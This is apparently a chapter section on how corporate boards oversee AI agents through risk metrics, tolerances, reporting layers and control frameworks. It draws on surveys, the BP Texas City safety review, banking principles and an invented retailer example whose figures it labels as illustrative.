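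In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published draft guidelines for consultation that similarly give the board and senior management responsibility for overseeing AI risk. The draft puts more emphasis than APRA's letter on identifying which AI systems matter most. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. A board could use these assessments to decide which agents it needs to hear about.

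### The White House Accord

The most specific recent statement about boards and AI in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models, and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

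Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signed text, in which the companies commit to four layers of control. First, they monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended access to other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

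The accord therefore affects boards, but only those of the companies that signed it. A retailer that buys an AI agent from one of these companies takes on no duty under the accord and doesn't automatically get to see the outside assessments, since none of the four layers requires the companies to share them with customers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both comply and give their boards results that can't be compared.

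Other companies could still copy the reporting arrangement, because it gives directors more than one account of the same controls. At the retailer, the head of payments might report that the gate is working, while an outside auditor reports that some payments bypass it. A board that heard only from the head of payments would have no reason to ask about the bypassed payments.

### What directors say they receive

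AI has quickly become a regular concern for boards. In a June 2026 NACD survey of 132 public company directors, 65% listed it among the top five business issues on their agendas, up from 27% in early 2025, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026).

Fewer boards have decided what managers should measure. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked 146 respondents which kinds of AI oversight their boards had carried out. These are some of the answers:

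| Activity | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Set aside time for AI at full board meetings | 62.33% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49.32% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36.30% |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 22.60% |
| Established metrics for management reporting | 6.16% |

The last figure represents nine people. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all boards, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 11%. Managers may still choose metrics and report them to the other 94% without being asked, but then the managers also decide what to leave out.

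The audit figure may be the more worrying one. A board that doesn't know where the company uses AI can't tell how many systems a report leaves out, however good the report's metrics are.

The nearest figure for 2026 comes from a PwC survey of about 600 directors of US public companies. *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, an article about the survey in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario, reports that only 18% gave a rating of good or excellent to the metrics they receive linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance. The other 82% rated them fair or poor or received none. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 18% does not show that practice has improved since NACD's 6%.

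In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 46% of directors rated the information they receive on AI strategy as good or excellent, compared with 25% for information on AI investments and their returns. APRA similarly found that boards hear a lot about the promise of AI but examine its risks less closely. A lack of knowledge may contribute, since 71% of the surveyed directors said their boards need stronger AI skills.

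*What Directors Think 2026* (2026) reports another survey, which Corporate Board Member ran in the fall of 2025 with the research arm of Diligent, a company that sells software to boards. Of the more than 200 directors of US public companies who responded, only 8% reported strong AI expertise on their boards, the lowest figure for any field in the survey. More directors (40%) found technology, including AI, hard to oversee than any other subject.

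The same survey found that 53% of directors do not often receive real-time data between meetings. Live data would not necessarily improve oversight, although the report treats the lack of it as a problem. A director who checked the refund agent's failure rates every morning would see mostly random variation and might start doing the engineers' job. The retailer's board mainly needs to hear promptly when a serious limit is broken.

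When directors chose up to two ways to improve their oversight of risk, 47% picked more frequent and structured discussions by the full board, and only 20% picked better management reporting. They most often named management reports as a valuable source of information on compliance (58%), just ahead of reports from internal audit or risk committees (56%).

In July 2026, Bank Director reported that 21% of respondents in its survey of banks said their board does not oversee AI risks at all, although 60% said their board had adjusted policies, reporting or oversight related to AI.

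### Board discussion and returns on AI

Consultants sometimes tell boards that paying more attention to AI will make it more profitable. For *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and senior executives around the world in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 26% said their board discusses AI at every meeting. The share was 63% among those who reported high returns from AI and 13% among those who reported low returns.

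Protiviti's press release, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), reverses this comparison, describing boards with AI as a standing item as "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns". About 18% of respondents reported high returns, 27% moderate and 55% low. Based on these shares, about 43% of organizations that discuss AI at every meeting report high returns, compared with about 9% of the others. The link is strong whichever way it is stated, but it does not show that discussion causes the returns.

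Success with AI may come before board attention to it. If an AI project saves a company $50 million, managers will want to present it to the board, and directors will want to hear about the next one. The low-return group includes companies for which it is "still early days" with AI, and some of their boards may have little to discuss yet.

The type of company may also affect both answers. AI is on the agenda of every board meeting at 55% of technology, media and telecommunications organizations, compared with 33% in financial services. Technology companies may also find it easier to make money from AI, regardless of what their boards discuss. Large organizations also discuss AI more often than average (about 40%), and they can spread the cost of an AI system over more customers.

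The returns are also perceptions, not figures from company accounts. The same person rated the returns and reported how often the board discusses AI, so someone enthusiastic about the company's AI work might overstate both. Protiviti notes that some respondents may have counted only discussions by the full board and not those in committees.

PwC's August 2026 report for boards contains a comparison with the same weakness, although it uses financial data. Among S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2025, excluding those that build the foundations of AI, companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%. Those that invested less fell 2% short. Comparing companies within a sector accounts for differences between sectors, but companies that were already doing well could also afford to spend more on AI. PwC and Protiviti both sell advice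 on AI, which gives them a reason to prefer the explanation that favors their business.

Researchers could get better evidence by following companies over time. They could match companies whose boards made AI a standing agenda item in a given year with similar companies whose boards did not, and compare measured returns before and after the change. They would also need to record what the boards discussed, because an hour on a vendor's presentation and an hour on why losses exceeded the approved limit both count as putting AI on the agenda.

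## Choosing and calculating the metrics a board reviews

It is better to plan a board report by starting from a decision that directors may have to make and working back to the records needed for it. Managers who start from whatever their software already counts will probably fill the report with failure rates and response times.

| Step | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Name the decision | May the agent keep paying ordinary refunds with no human review? |
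| Name the harm or result at stake | Money paid to customers who aren't owed it |
| Set the risk tolerance | A loss of at most $20,000 in 28 days |
| Find the records | Gate log, payment system, sample reviews, complaints |
| Choose the calculation | Estimated loss from wrongful refunds |

Directors should set the tolerance before they see the current loss, or they may accept whatever the agent loses now. They can ask what loss would change their decision. If the agent saves $90,000 in staff costs every 28 days, it is still well worth having after a $20,000 loss, but might not be after an $80,000 loss. For some harms, such as payments that break sanctions law, the tolerance may be zero.

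The search for records often reveals gaps, such as the losses missing from the refund log. The report should list those losses as unmeasured until the retailer measures them, and should not substitute a failure rate.

The choice of calculation can decide whether the board hears about a problem. Suppose complaints and audits confirm 40 wrongful refunds, which cost $350 each, including the work of correcting them. The confirmed loss is $14,000, which is within the tolerance. But the estimate from the random sample described earlier was that the gate passed about 190 refunds it should have blocked. At $350 each, those would cost $66,500, and the sample's range of 60 to 440 refunds gives a loss between $21,000 and $154,000. The actual loss may be lower, because staff may have stopped some of these refunds and unnoticed errors may be smaller than average, but the best estimate is more than three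 times the tolerance. When a board approves a tolerance, it should also approve how the loss will be calculated.

### What the board needs from the three diagnostic metrics

Per-predicate failure rates, approval rates and anchor freshness mostly go to the people who can act on them rather than to the board. When one of these metrics reveals a serious fault, directors need to know which limit the company breached, for how long, how much money was at risk and whether the repair is overdue.

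| Diagnostic metric | Stays with the operating team | Goes to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Per-predicate failure rate | The rate for each check, alerts, policy versions | Forbidden payments that went out, how long the check was broken, the money involved |
| Approval rate | The rate itself, review times, each reviewer's results | Money lost on bad refunds that staff approved, a catch rate below the approved minimum |
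| Anchor freshness | Current freshness, job age, failed attempts | Time over the limit, the value of payments with unprotected records, unexplained mismatches |

Suppose a policy update breaks the eligibility check, which then passes every refund for 30 hours. An engineer would see the failure rate drop from 1.5% to zero. Directors need to know that the agent handled about 1,800 refunds without a working check. At the usual rate, about 27 of these would have been ineligible, at a cost of $9,450. The loss could be higher if customers discovered the fault and told their friends.

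The duration should run from the start of the fault. If the engineer finds it after 29 hours and repairs it in one, a manager could truthfully report a one-hour repair even though the retailer was exposed for 30 hours.

For human approvals, the board needs to know how much the mistakes cost. Teams A and B both approved 97% of large refunds, but team A paid three bad ones and team B paid 26. If a large refund averages $600, the mistakes cost $1,800 for team A and $15,600 for team B.

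An anchoring failure usually creates an exposure, not a loss. If anchoring stops for nine hours, the retailer pays about 500 refunds whose records someone could alter without detection. At an average of $60 each, those refunds total about $30,000. Probably nobody altered the records, so the report shouldn't add this sum to the money lost on wrongful refunds.

The retailer can also estimate the most an agent could pay out wrongly before anyone stops it:

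maximum exposure = payments per hour × largest payment without human review × hours until someone stops the agent

If the refund agent makes 60 payments an hour of up to $200 each, and staff could take six hours to stop it, the maximum exposure is $72,000. This assumes the agent keeps its usual pace, but a fault might speed it up. A fixed cap on total payments per hour would make the figure more reliable.

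The count of overdue repairs should use each repair's original due date. If managers can move the date whenever a repair is late, a repair may take six months and never count as overdue.

### One portfolio, four calculations

Suppose the retailer also has an AI tool that writes product descriptions and an AI agent that sets credit limits on its store card. These two systems and the refund agent together take one million actions in 28 days. The table uses confirmed errors.

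| System | Actions | Errors | Error rate | Loss per error | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refund agent | 40,000 | 40 | 0.10% | $350 | $14,000 |
| Copywriting tool | 955,000 | 955 | 0.10% | $2 | $1,910 |
| Credit-limit agent | 5,000 | 100 | 2.00% | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| All systems | 1,000,000 | 1,095 | 0.11% | $380 | $415,910 |

The pooled error rate, which is all errors divided by all actions, is 0.11%. A director who saw only this figure would probably think the company had little to worry about. The credit agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong and causes about 96% of the loss, but it takes only 0.5% of the actions, so it has little effect on the pooled rate:

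pooled rate = (4% × 0.1%) + (95.5% × 0.1%) + (0.5% × 2%) = 0.1095%

The pooled rate can improve even while losses rise. If the credit agent's error rate doubled to 4% and the copywriting tool's fell from 0.10% to 0.08%, the pooled rate would fall to 0.10%, but the total loss would nearly double to about $815,500.

A simple average of the three error rates is 0.73%. It gives the credit agent more weight, but the company could lower the average by buying harmless software. Ten more tools with error rates of 0.1% would reduce it to 0.25% without preventing any bad credit decisions.

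Reporting the highest error rate instead would draw attention to the credit agent's 2%. However, the highest rate often comes from a system that has hardly run. A new tool with one error in ten actions has a rate of 10%, even if the error cost nothing. The largest single loss is more useful to a board, since an average of $4,000 per error could include one error that cost $90,000.

The board could also count the systems that exceed their tolerances. Suppose the tolerances are $20,000 for refunds, $5,000 for copywriting and $150,000 for credit. Confirmed losses put one of the three systems over its tolerance. If the board uses the sample estimate for refunds, two are over. The count is easy to read and works for a company with hundreds of systems, but it treats a system $1 over its tolerance the same as the credit agent, which is $250,000 over. Raising the credit tolerance to $500,000 would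 also lower the count, so the report should show any change to a tolerance and who approved it.

The loss-weighted total multiplies each system's errors by their average cost and adds up the results. It comes closest to what directors want to know, but it depends on the cost assumed for each error. Customers who received too much credit may not default for months, so the $4,000 assumed for each credit error is partly a forecast. The retailer should later compare it with actual defaults. In this example, the credit agent would still cause 86% of the loss even if each credit error cost only $1,000.

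Some harms need their own lines in the report because money is a poor measure of them. If the credit agent unlawfully gave women lower limits than men with the same finances, the retailer might lose very little until a regulator found out. A wrongly refused refund even saves the retailer money at first.

For this portfolio, the board should see each system's loss beside its tolerance, plus the largest single loss. It doesn't need the pooled error rate.

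### What BP's leaders saw before Texas City

The experience of the oil company BP shows what can happen when a board report measures the wrong harm. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

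The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rarer but can kill many people at once. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP relied mainly on injury rates to judge both. The panel concluded that improving injury rates gave BP a "false sense of confidence" about process safety.

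BP reported to the board committee responsible for safety that injury frequency had fallen 16% in 2003 and a further 6% in 2004. Over the same two years, incidents at Texas City in which oil, gas or other material escaped from equipment rose from 399 to 493 and then 607, a 52% increase.

In mid-2003, managers told the committee that they would monitor such leaks and the share of planned inspections that were overdue, but the panel found neither metric in the later annual reports. The report for 2003 instead noted that major incidents related to the condition of equipment had fallen from 63 to 37 across BP. The panel considered such incidents too infrequent for a useful year-to-year comparison. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large, but less reporting could, and the panel thought BP's system probably led to underreporting.

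Combining the refineries' results made the warnings harder to see. Each refinery reported its own results, but managers higher up combined them, and the reports that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed figures for individual refineries. The refineries also counted overdue inspections differently, so adding their numbers would produce a meaningless total. At the end of 2005, the Carson refinery had 362 overdue inspections of whole piping systems, while Toledo had 1,803 of single points on pipes.

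After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP acknowledged that a common injury measure could obscure other risks. Yet its annual report for 2005 still mainly tracked injuries and environmental results. The report described BP's performance, excluding the Texas City explosion, as in line with past improvement.

The case shows that success in controlling one harm is weak evidence of success in controlling another. A retailer could make a similar mistake by judging its refund agent on customer complaints, which seldom reveal overpayments. The case doesn't prove that better metrics would have prevented the explosion. The panel worked with hindsight, and BP had told it not to determine the cause or assign blame. The board committee had also received written accounts of serious process incidents, so it was at least partly informed.

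### Indicators in four tiers

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigated the explosion, recommended an industry standard for process safety indicators. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, it wanted the oil industry's trade association (API) and the main refinery workers' union to lead the work together. The standard was to include lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which measure weaknesses that could cause harm.

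The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010 and now in its third edition (2021). It sorts indicators into four tiers. The previous edition, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016), lists the tier names in its contents. The refund agent examples below are an analogy and not part of the standard.

| Tier | In a refinery | For the refund agent |
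|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process safety events with greater consequences | A fault that pays out $50,000 wrongly |
| 2 | Process safety events with lesser consequences | A single wrongful refund |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A large fraudulent refund that only the last check stopped |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management system performance | Overdue repairs, missed checks of the log |

In testimony for API, Keim gave examples of Tier 4 indicators, such as whether a company completes safety training and inspections of critical equipment on schedule. Companies must use Tier 4 indicators to conform to the standard, but they should choose ones that fit how they manage their own hazards. This makes the indicators more relevant to each site but harder to compare between companies.

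API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual facilities. Boards need more than the top two tiers, because a board that sees only past harm learns about a weak control after the loss. In 2006, BP's board committee began monitoring six process safety metrics, half of them leading indicators, including overdue inspections and tests. An AI report could likewise include a few lower-tier metrics for controls whose failure could be very expensive.

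The 2016 edition of the standard also added the option to weight events by severity, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics*. This weighting resembles the loss-weighted total for the retailer's portfolio.

A tier system still depends on people who understand the numbers. BP tracked leaks and overdue inspections before the explosion, but its managers did not understand what they meant. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to use new indicators.

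### A one-page specimen report

The retailer's report could look like this. All the figures are invented, and several come from the examples above.

| Metric | Latest 28 days | Trend | Tolerance | Coverage | Decision sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from credit-limit errors | $400,000 | Up from $180,000, then $280,000 | $150,000 | All 5,000 decisions | Require staff approval for every credit increase |
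| Estimated loss from wrongful refunds | $66,500 (range $21,000 to $154,000); $14,000 confirmed | First estimate | $20,000 | 99.5% of refund payments | Halve the limit for refunds without review until a larger sample is ready |
| Most the refund agent could pay out before someone stops it | $72,000 | Unchanged | $100,000 | Ordinary refunds | None |
| Planted bad refunds that staff caught | 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 last time | At least 40 of 50 | Large refunds | None |
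| Longest period without log protection | 9 hours | Up from 2 hours | 6 hours | Refund agent only | Fund the same protection for the credit agent |
| Serious repairs overdue | 2, the older by 41 days | Up from none | None by more than 30 days | All three measured systems | Question the head of credit |
| AI systems with measured losses | 3 of 5 | Up from 2 of 5 | All 5 by next quarter | Systems found in supplier invoices and staff surveys | Suspend any system still unmeasured after the deadline |
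| Staff costs saved by the refund agent | $90,000 | Steady | At least $60,000 | Refund agent only | Postpone the contract renewal until the larger sample is ready |

Reading the trend column takes some judgement. The credit agent's errors rose from 45 to 70 to 100, an increase too large to blame on chance. But a change from 43 to 45 planted refunds caught could easily be chance, and nobody should present it as an improvement.

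The range for wrongful refunds is wide because the sample contained only five bad ones. If reviewers checked 4,000 refunds and found 20 bad ones, the estimate would still be $66,500, but the range would narrow to about $41,000 to $103,000. The board could then be fairly confident that the loss was over the limit.

Coverage may be the hardest column to complete. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI governance. The company had trouble deciding which systems counted as AI, and its approach made a full inventory difficult, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which systems to examine in depth. A board in this position can't assume that the systems it hears about are typical, because managers may put forward the ones they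 are proudest of.

The example leaves out the copywriting tool because its loss is tiny. But if the tool falsely claimed that a child's car seat had passed a safety test, the cost could be far more than $2, so managers should report that error separately.

The board report should end with a list of metrics that managers have removed or redefined since the last meeting. With such a list, BP's directors might have noticed that the figures promised in 2003 never arrived.

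### The healthcare metrics and the Basel principles

The three ownership and control metrics mentioned earlier belong to a set of seven in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, which also defines four maturity levels. The table shows the thresholds for Level 2, where basic controls are in place, and the average result for a simulated medium-sized hospital system after six months under the paper's full governance framework.

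| Metric | Level 2 threshold | Stated basis | Simulated average |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Agents with a named owner | At least 80% | Expert judgement | 89.4% |
| Median time to revoke an agent's credentials | At most 14 days | Expert judgement | 3.1 days |
| Tool calls logged | At least 60% | Regulatory expectation | 86.5% |
| Agents running without an active owner or approval | At most 10% | Simulation parameter | 6.4% |
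| Workflows limited to the minimum necessary patient data | At least 60% | Regulatory expectation | 71.7% |
| Agents outside their approved configuration | At most 15% | Assumption | 14.6% |
| Incidents per agent per month | At most 0.10 | Expert judgement | 0.12 |

An organization reaches a level only if it meets all seven thresholds at once. Between 18% and 21% of simulated organizations with the full framework reached Level 2, and none with a weaker form of governance did. The paper suggests that slow removal of credentials often keeps organizations from reaching a level. In the table, though, the average organization easily meets the threshold for credential removal and misses only the one for incidents.

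These results can't show that the thresholds are right, because the researchers also chose how often problems occurred and how often each form of governance detected them. The label "regulatory expectation" also offers limited support for the thresholds, because the paper acknowledges that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not prescribe controls specific to AI agents. Logging 60% of tool calls therefore does not mean that a hospital has met a legal standard.

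The researchers also tested whether two of the metrics gave early warning of incidents. In medium-sized organizations with no governance, the share of agents without an owner and the share outside their approved configuration both had a correlation of about 0.6 with incidents a month later. In small organizations the correlation was about 0.4. In large ones it was about −0.5, so higher readings tended to come before fewer incidents. The researchers attribute this to incident rates leveling off in large organizations while the other problems keep growing. Because the correlation changed sign with organization size even in a simple simulation, a company should test a warning metric on its own records before showing it to directors as a forecast.

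The retailer could usefully borrow the metric for agents without an owner, which its specimen report lacks. The median time to revoke credentials is less suitable for a board. If 51 of 100 retired agents lose their access within a day and the other 49 keep it for a year, the median is still no more than a day. Directors would learn more from the number of retired agents that still have access. The incident rate has the same weakness as the pooled error rate, because an incident that exposes one patient's record counts the same as one that exposes 10,000.

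Banks have older guidance on the quality of the reports themselves. In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239. It was a response to the financial crisis, when many banks could not add up their exposures quickly or accurately. The principles apply to the largest banks and are not about AI, but most of them would suit an AI report.

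Under BCBS 239, a bank should be able to collect all its important risk data and break it down by business line, legal entity, region and other groupings. It should also reconcile its reports with other records. The retailer does both when it splits the $415,910 by system and compares the refund log with the payment system. Under BCBS 239, the board is also responsible for deciding what information it needs, and directors should object when reports fall short.

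Under the principles, a report should also include forward-looking information, such as forecasts and stress tests. The specimen report is weak here because only the maximum exposure describes something that hasn't happened yet. The retailer could add a scenario in which the agent's supplier releases a faulty update during the Christmas sales.

Good reporting of this kind is difficult even for companies with large budgets and strict supervisors. In November 2023, ten years after publishing the principles, the committee reported that only two of the 31 large banks it assessed fully complied with all of them.

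### Targets, composite scores and colours

A metric can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve the number itself. Mökander and Floridi cite this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in their account of the AstraZeneca audit. A refund manager with a target for the catch rate could plant easier test cases. A manager with a target for overdue repairs could mark repairs complete before anyone tested them.

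BP's experience supports both sides of the argument about targets. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel quoted a safety standard's warning that relying only on injury figures can create pressure to "manage the numbers". BP's internal auditors had warned in 2004 that the company's emphasis on results might discourage people from reporting problems. But the panel also criticised BP for leaving leaks and overdue inspections out of managers' performance contracts. Managers had targets for other things, and these metrics got too little attention.

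Removing all targets would therefore be a poor solution. The retailer could reward managers for completing repairs that internal auditors have tested, which is harder to fake than a low number of reported errors. It could judge the review desk on wrongful refusals as well as the catch rate. The person whose bonus depends on a metric should not choose the sample or calculate the result.

Boards also need to discuss the numbers they review. AstraZeneca's auditors asked teams open questions about how and why they had built their systems, rather than relying on yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi found that the most productive moments came when auditors and staff debated how to measure a system's properties. They concluded that metrics in this work serve mainly to prompt such discussion. AstraZeneca funded one of the two researchers' doctoral studentships. The study did not measure whether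 the audit made any AI system safer.

A composite score combines several metrics into one number, which helps directors with little time follow a trend or compare many systems. But a good result in one area can offset a bad one in another. If the retailer gives the credit agent 20 out of 100 for losses, 95 for human review and 95 for log protection, the average is 70. That sounds acceptable, even though the agent loses more than twice what the board allowed.

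One remedy is to require minimum results before calculating a score. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a rule like this for AI systems that affect people's rights. The rule excludes any use that fails a minimum condition, however well it performs otherwise, and compares only the remaining uses on other criteria. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results. Under such a rule, the retailer's credit agent would get no overall score until its losses were within tolerance.

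The healthcare paper's requirement to pass all seven tests also stops good results from cancelling out bad ones, but it gives a hospital that narrowly misses one threshold the same level as one that fails all seven. Composite scores are safer when a mistake in the ranking does little harm, such as when deciding which of 200 AI systems an auditor should review first.

Traffic-light colours also help a director who has ten minutes to read the report, because the red lines are usually the right ones to read first. But a loss of $149,000 would be green and one of $151,000 red, though the difference hardly matters, while losses of $151,000 and $400,000 would both be red. A colour also hides uncertainty, such as the wide range for wrongful refunds. The report should print the number beside each colour and assign colours by a rule that managers can't change between meetings.

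A green rating can be wrong if the data behind it are unreliable. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue inspections at the end of every year from 2000 to 2004, so it would have been rated green each time. When the panel's technical consultants visited in 2006, they found several overdue inspections of pressure vessels and many of piping, and the panel questioned whether the refinery's figures were valid. The retailer could use a fourth colour, such as grey, to mark results that nobody outside the responsible team has checked.

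## Dividing responsibility between dashboards

If refund records go unprotected for nine hours, directors will probably learn of it from the one-page report weeks later. Someone else has to notice the fault that morning, decide whether the refund agent keeps running and get the anchoring repaired. A company therefore needs several dashboards, and for each one it should decide who reads it, what that person may do and whom they must tell.

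The table shows one way for the retailer to do this. The deadlines and powers are part of the invented example.

| Layer | Question | Main metrics | Reviews | May | Must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators (on-call engineer, review desk) | What broke, and where? | Failure rate of each check, review queue, anchor freshness | Daily, and at every alert | Pause the agent, undo an update | Head of payments, if a fault lasts an hour after the alert or money goes out wrongly |
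| System owner (head of payments) | Is the agent working within its limits? | Wrongful refunds, escalation rate, overdue repairs | Weekly | Stop or restrict the agent | Risk officer, the same day, if it exceeds a limit |
| Risk and compliance (risk officer) | Do the controls work, and are the numbers right? | Coverage, sample reviews, catch rate, changes to thresholds | Monthly, and after every breach | Order a stop, refuse a looser threshold | Chief operating officer, within two hours of confirming a breach |
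| Executives (chief operating officer) | Is the risk worth running? | Losses against tolerance for every AI system | Monthly | Stop any system, pay for repairs | Chair of the board committee, within a day of certain serious events |
| Board committee | Are risk and results within what the board approved? | The one-page report | Quarterly | Order managers to limit or stop a system, propose new tolerances | Full board |
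| Internal audit | Can the board rely on what it hears? | Board figures traced to records, results of drills | Planned audits and surprise tests | See any record or person, but not run the agent | Board committee, directly |

Faults in AI agents can easily go unnoticed when several teams share responsibility for the system. At the retailer, the payments department runs the refund agent, the IT department runs the log servers and an outside company timestamps the anchors. Each might assume that another is checking for faults.

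Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, modelled how well different engineering teams would detect, contain and escalate a set of failures. Conventional software teams had no serious gaps, while teams running autonomous agents had five. In four of the five, escalation failed because nobody owned the part of the system where the problem arose. In the model, naming owners for three such parts closed all five gaps. Iyer did not observe real teams, and the result assumes that teams with agents lack these owners today. Only three engineering managers checked whether the model matched their experience. Still, naming an owner takes very little effort, so the retailer could make the head of payments answerable for anchoring even though other people run the servers.

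### The three lines model

The table's division of duties draws on the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revised version, published in July 2026 and written mainly for boards. In the model, managers and their staff own the risks and run the controls. Risk, compliance and other specialists support, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors independently check whether the whole arrangement works and answer to the board.

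A risk officer is not fully independent of management. In the previous version of the model, the IIA explained that this is true of all risk specialists, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Internal auditors protect their independence by making no such decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they recently ran. The table therefore gives auditors no power over the refund agent. If they had chosen the six-hour limit on anchor freshness, they would later have to judge their own choice.

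Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the IIA's new description of the specialists is so broad that it could cover information security, finance and even production supervisors, many of whom also run controls. Marks also asks what decision by a board or senior managers the model would change.

For the refund agent, it would change at least two. The head of payments could not loosen a limit without the risk officer's agreement. If the information security team ran the anchoring job, someone else would have to check that it worked.

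Automation makes this separation harder to keep. ICAEW's *Unpicking the Three Lines* notes that compliance checks are now often automated and run alongside daily operations in real time. This gives a risk officer faster results, but the officer may be reading the same data feed as the engineers. If the feed loses 200 payments, both dashboards will be wrong by the same amount, and the matching figures will seem to confirm each other. The risk officer should take at least some figures from another source, such as the payment system.

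### Who may change a threshold

The people who run a system usually know best where its thresholds should be. They also have to answer the alarms and explain the breaches, so they have a reason to prefer looser thresholds. A head of payments who is tired of night-time calls could raise the anchoring alarm from 90 minutes to 12 hours, and the dashboard would then show far fewer problems.

Changing how a company measures a risk can have the same effect as moving the limit. Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank that collapsed in March 2023, had repeatedly exceeded its long-term limits on interest rate risk since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank dealt with a breach in April 2022 by making counterintuitive assumptions about the duration of its deposits instead of managing the risk. The Federal Reserve also found that management did not give the full board adequate information about risks.

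The retailer could repeat this on a small scale by keeping its six-hour limit but measuring job age instead of anchor freshness, which would hide a stalled anchor. Changing how a metric is calculated should therefore require the same approval as changing its limit.

Operators can still propose changes and should be free to tighten an alarm on their own. Loosening one should require the risk officer's agreement, and only the board should change a tolerance it set. This separation doesn't guarantee good metrics. Silicon Valley Bank's board set the bank's risk appetite metrics, but the Federal Reserve found that they gave limited visibility into the bank's vulnerabilities.

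### Duties in a proposed governance framework

In their 2026 book on data governance for AI agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose dividing similar duties among a governance council, an AI governance officer and engineers. They have not tested this framework in a company. The council sets the risk appetite and the main thresholds, such as the value above which a person must review an action. The officer, who reports to the chief executive instead of the head of technology, turns these into detailed rules. Engineers build and run the controls, and are responsible for whether each control exists and works, but not for the policy behind it.

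The book assigns each task to someone who does the work and someone who is accountable for the result. It also lists events that must be escalated to the council. The table shows five of the book's seven tasks in simplified terms.

| Task | Answers for it | Does the work | Goes up to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what agents may do | Council | Officer and engineers | Any permission above the approved level |
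| Checking actions at the gate | Officer | Engineers | Gate coverage below target, any bypass |
| Keeping records | Officer | Engineers | Any action without a record |
| Setting budgets and emergency stops | Council | Officer and engineers | Any emergency stop, any irreversible action without review |
| Changing rules and thresholds | Council | Officer | Any change that nobody recorded |

Some of these triggers would go off far too often. The book illustrates its dashboard with invented data for a fleet of agents that takes 120,000 actions a quarter, and its target is for at least 98% of actions to pass through a gate. A fleet that just met the target would leave 2,400 actions a quarter outside the gate. If each counted as a bypass, the council would get about 26 alerts a day. It would be better to send the council the total, plus any single bypass that involved a lot of money.

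The book also treats "board or governance council" as one layer, but the council it describes is mostly managers from data, security, legal and business teams, with only one outside member. The retailer could place such a council at the executive layer and leave the risk tolerances to the directors, so that managers don't approve the limits on their own work.

### Policy Cards

A company can also write thresholds and duties into a file that software reads. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard format for such files, with one card for each deployed agent. Compliance staff write the rules and engineers make sure the agent follows them, so the engineers don't have to interpret the law. Any change creates a new version that needs approval.

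One example card governs an agent that suggests how urgently patients need care.

| Part of the card | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent may suggest a routine category | Vital signs present, risk score below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8, no red-flag symptom |
| Agent must escalate | Red-flag symptom, confidence below 0.8, a missing vital sign, or chest pain in a patient aged 65 or over |
| Agent may never | Issue a diagnosis or prescription |
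| Other warnings | Bias measure of 0.1 or more, intake longer than 300 seconds |
| Review | Every 14 days, under the clinical governance board |
| Targets over 30 days | Median handover to a clinician of 15 minutes; clinicians judge 90% of escalations warranted |
| Automatic failure | A diagnosis, a prescription, or triage without vital signs |

An automatic failure triggers the card's rollback plan straight away, however good the 30-day averages are, because one prescription by an agent that must never prescribe is serious even if the other 10,000 cases went well.

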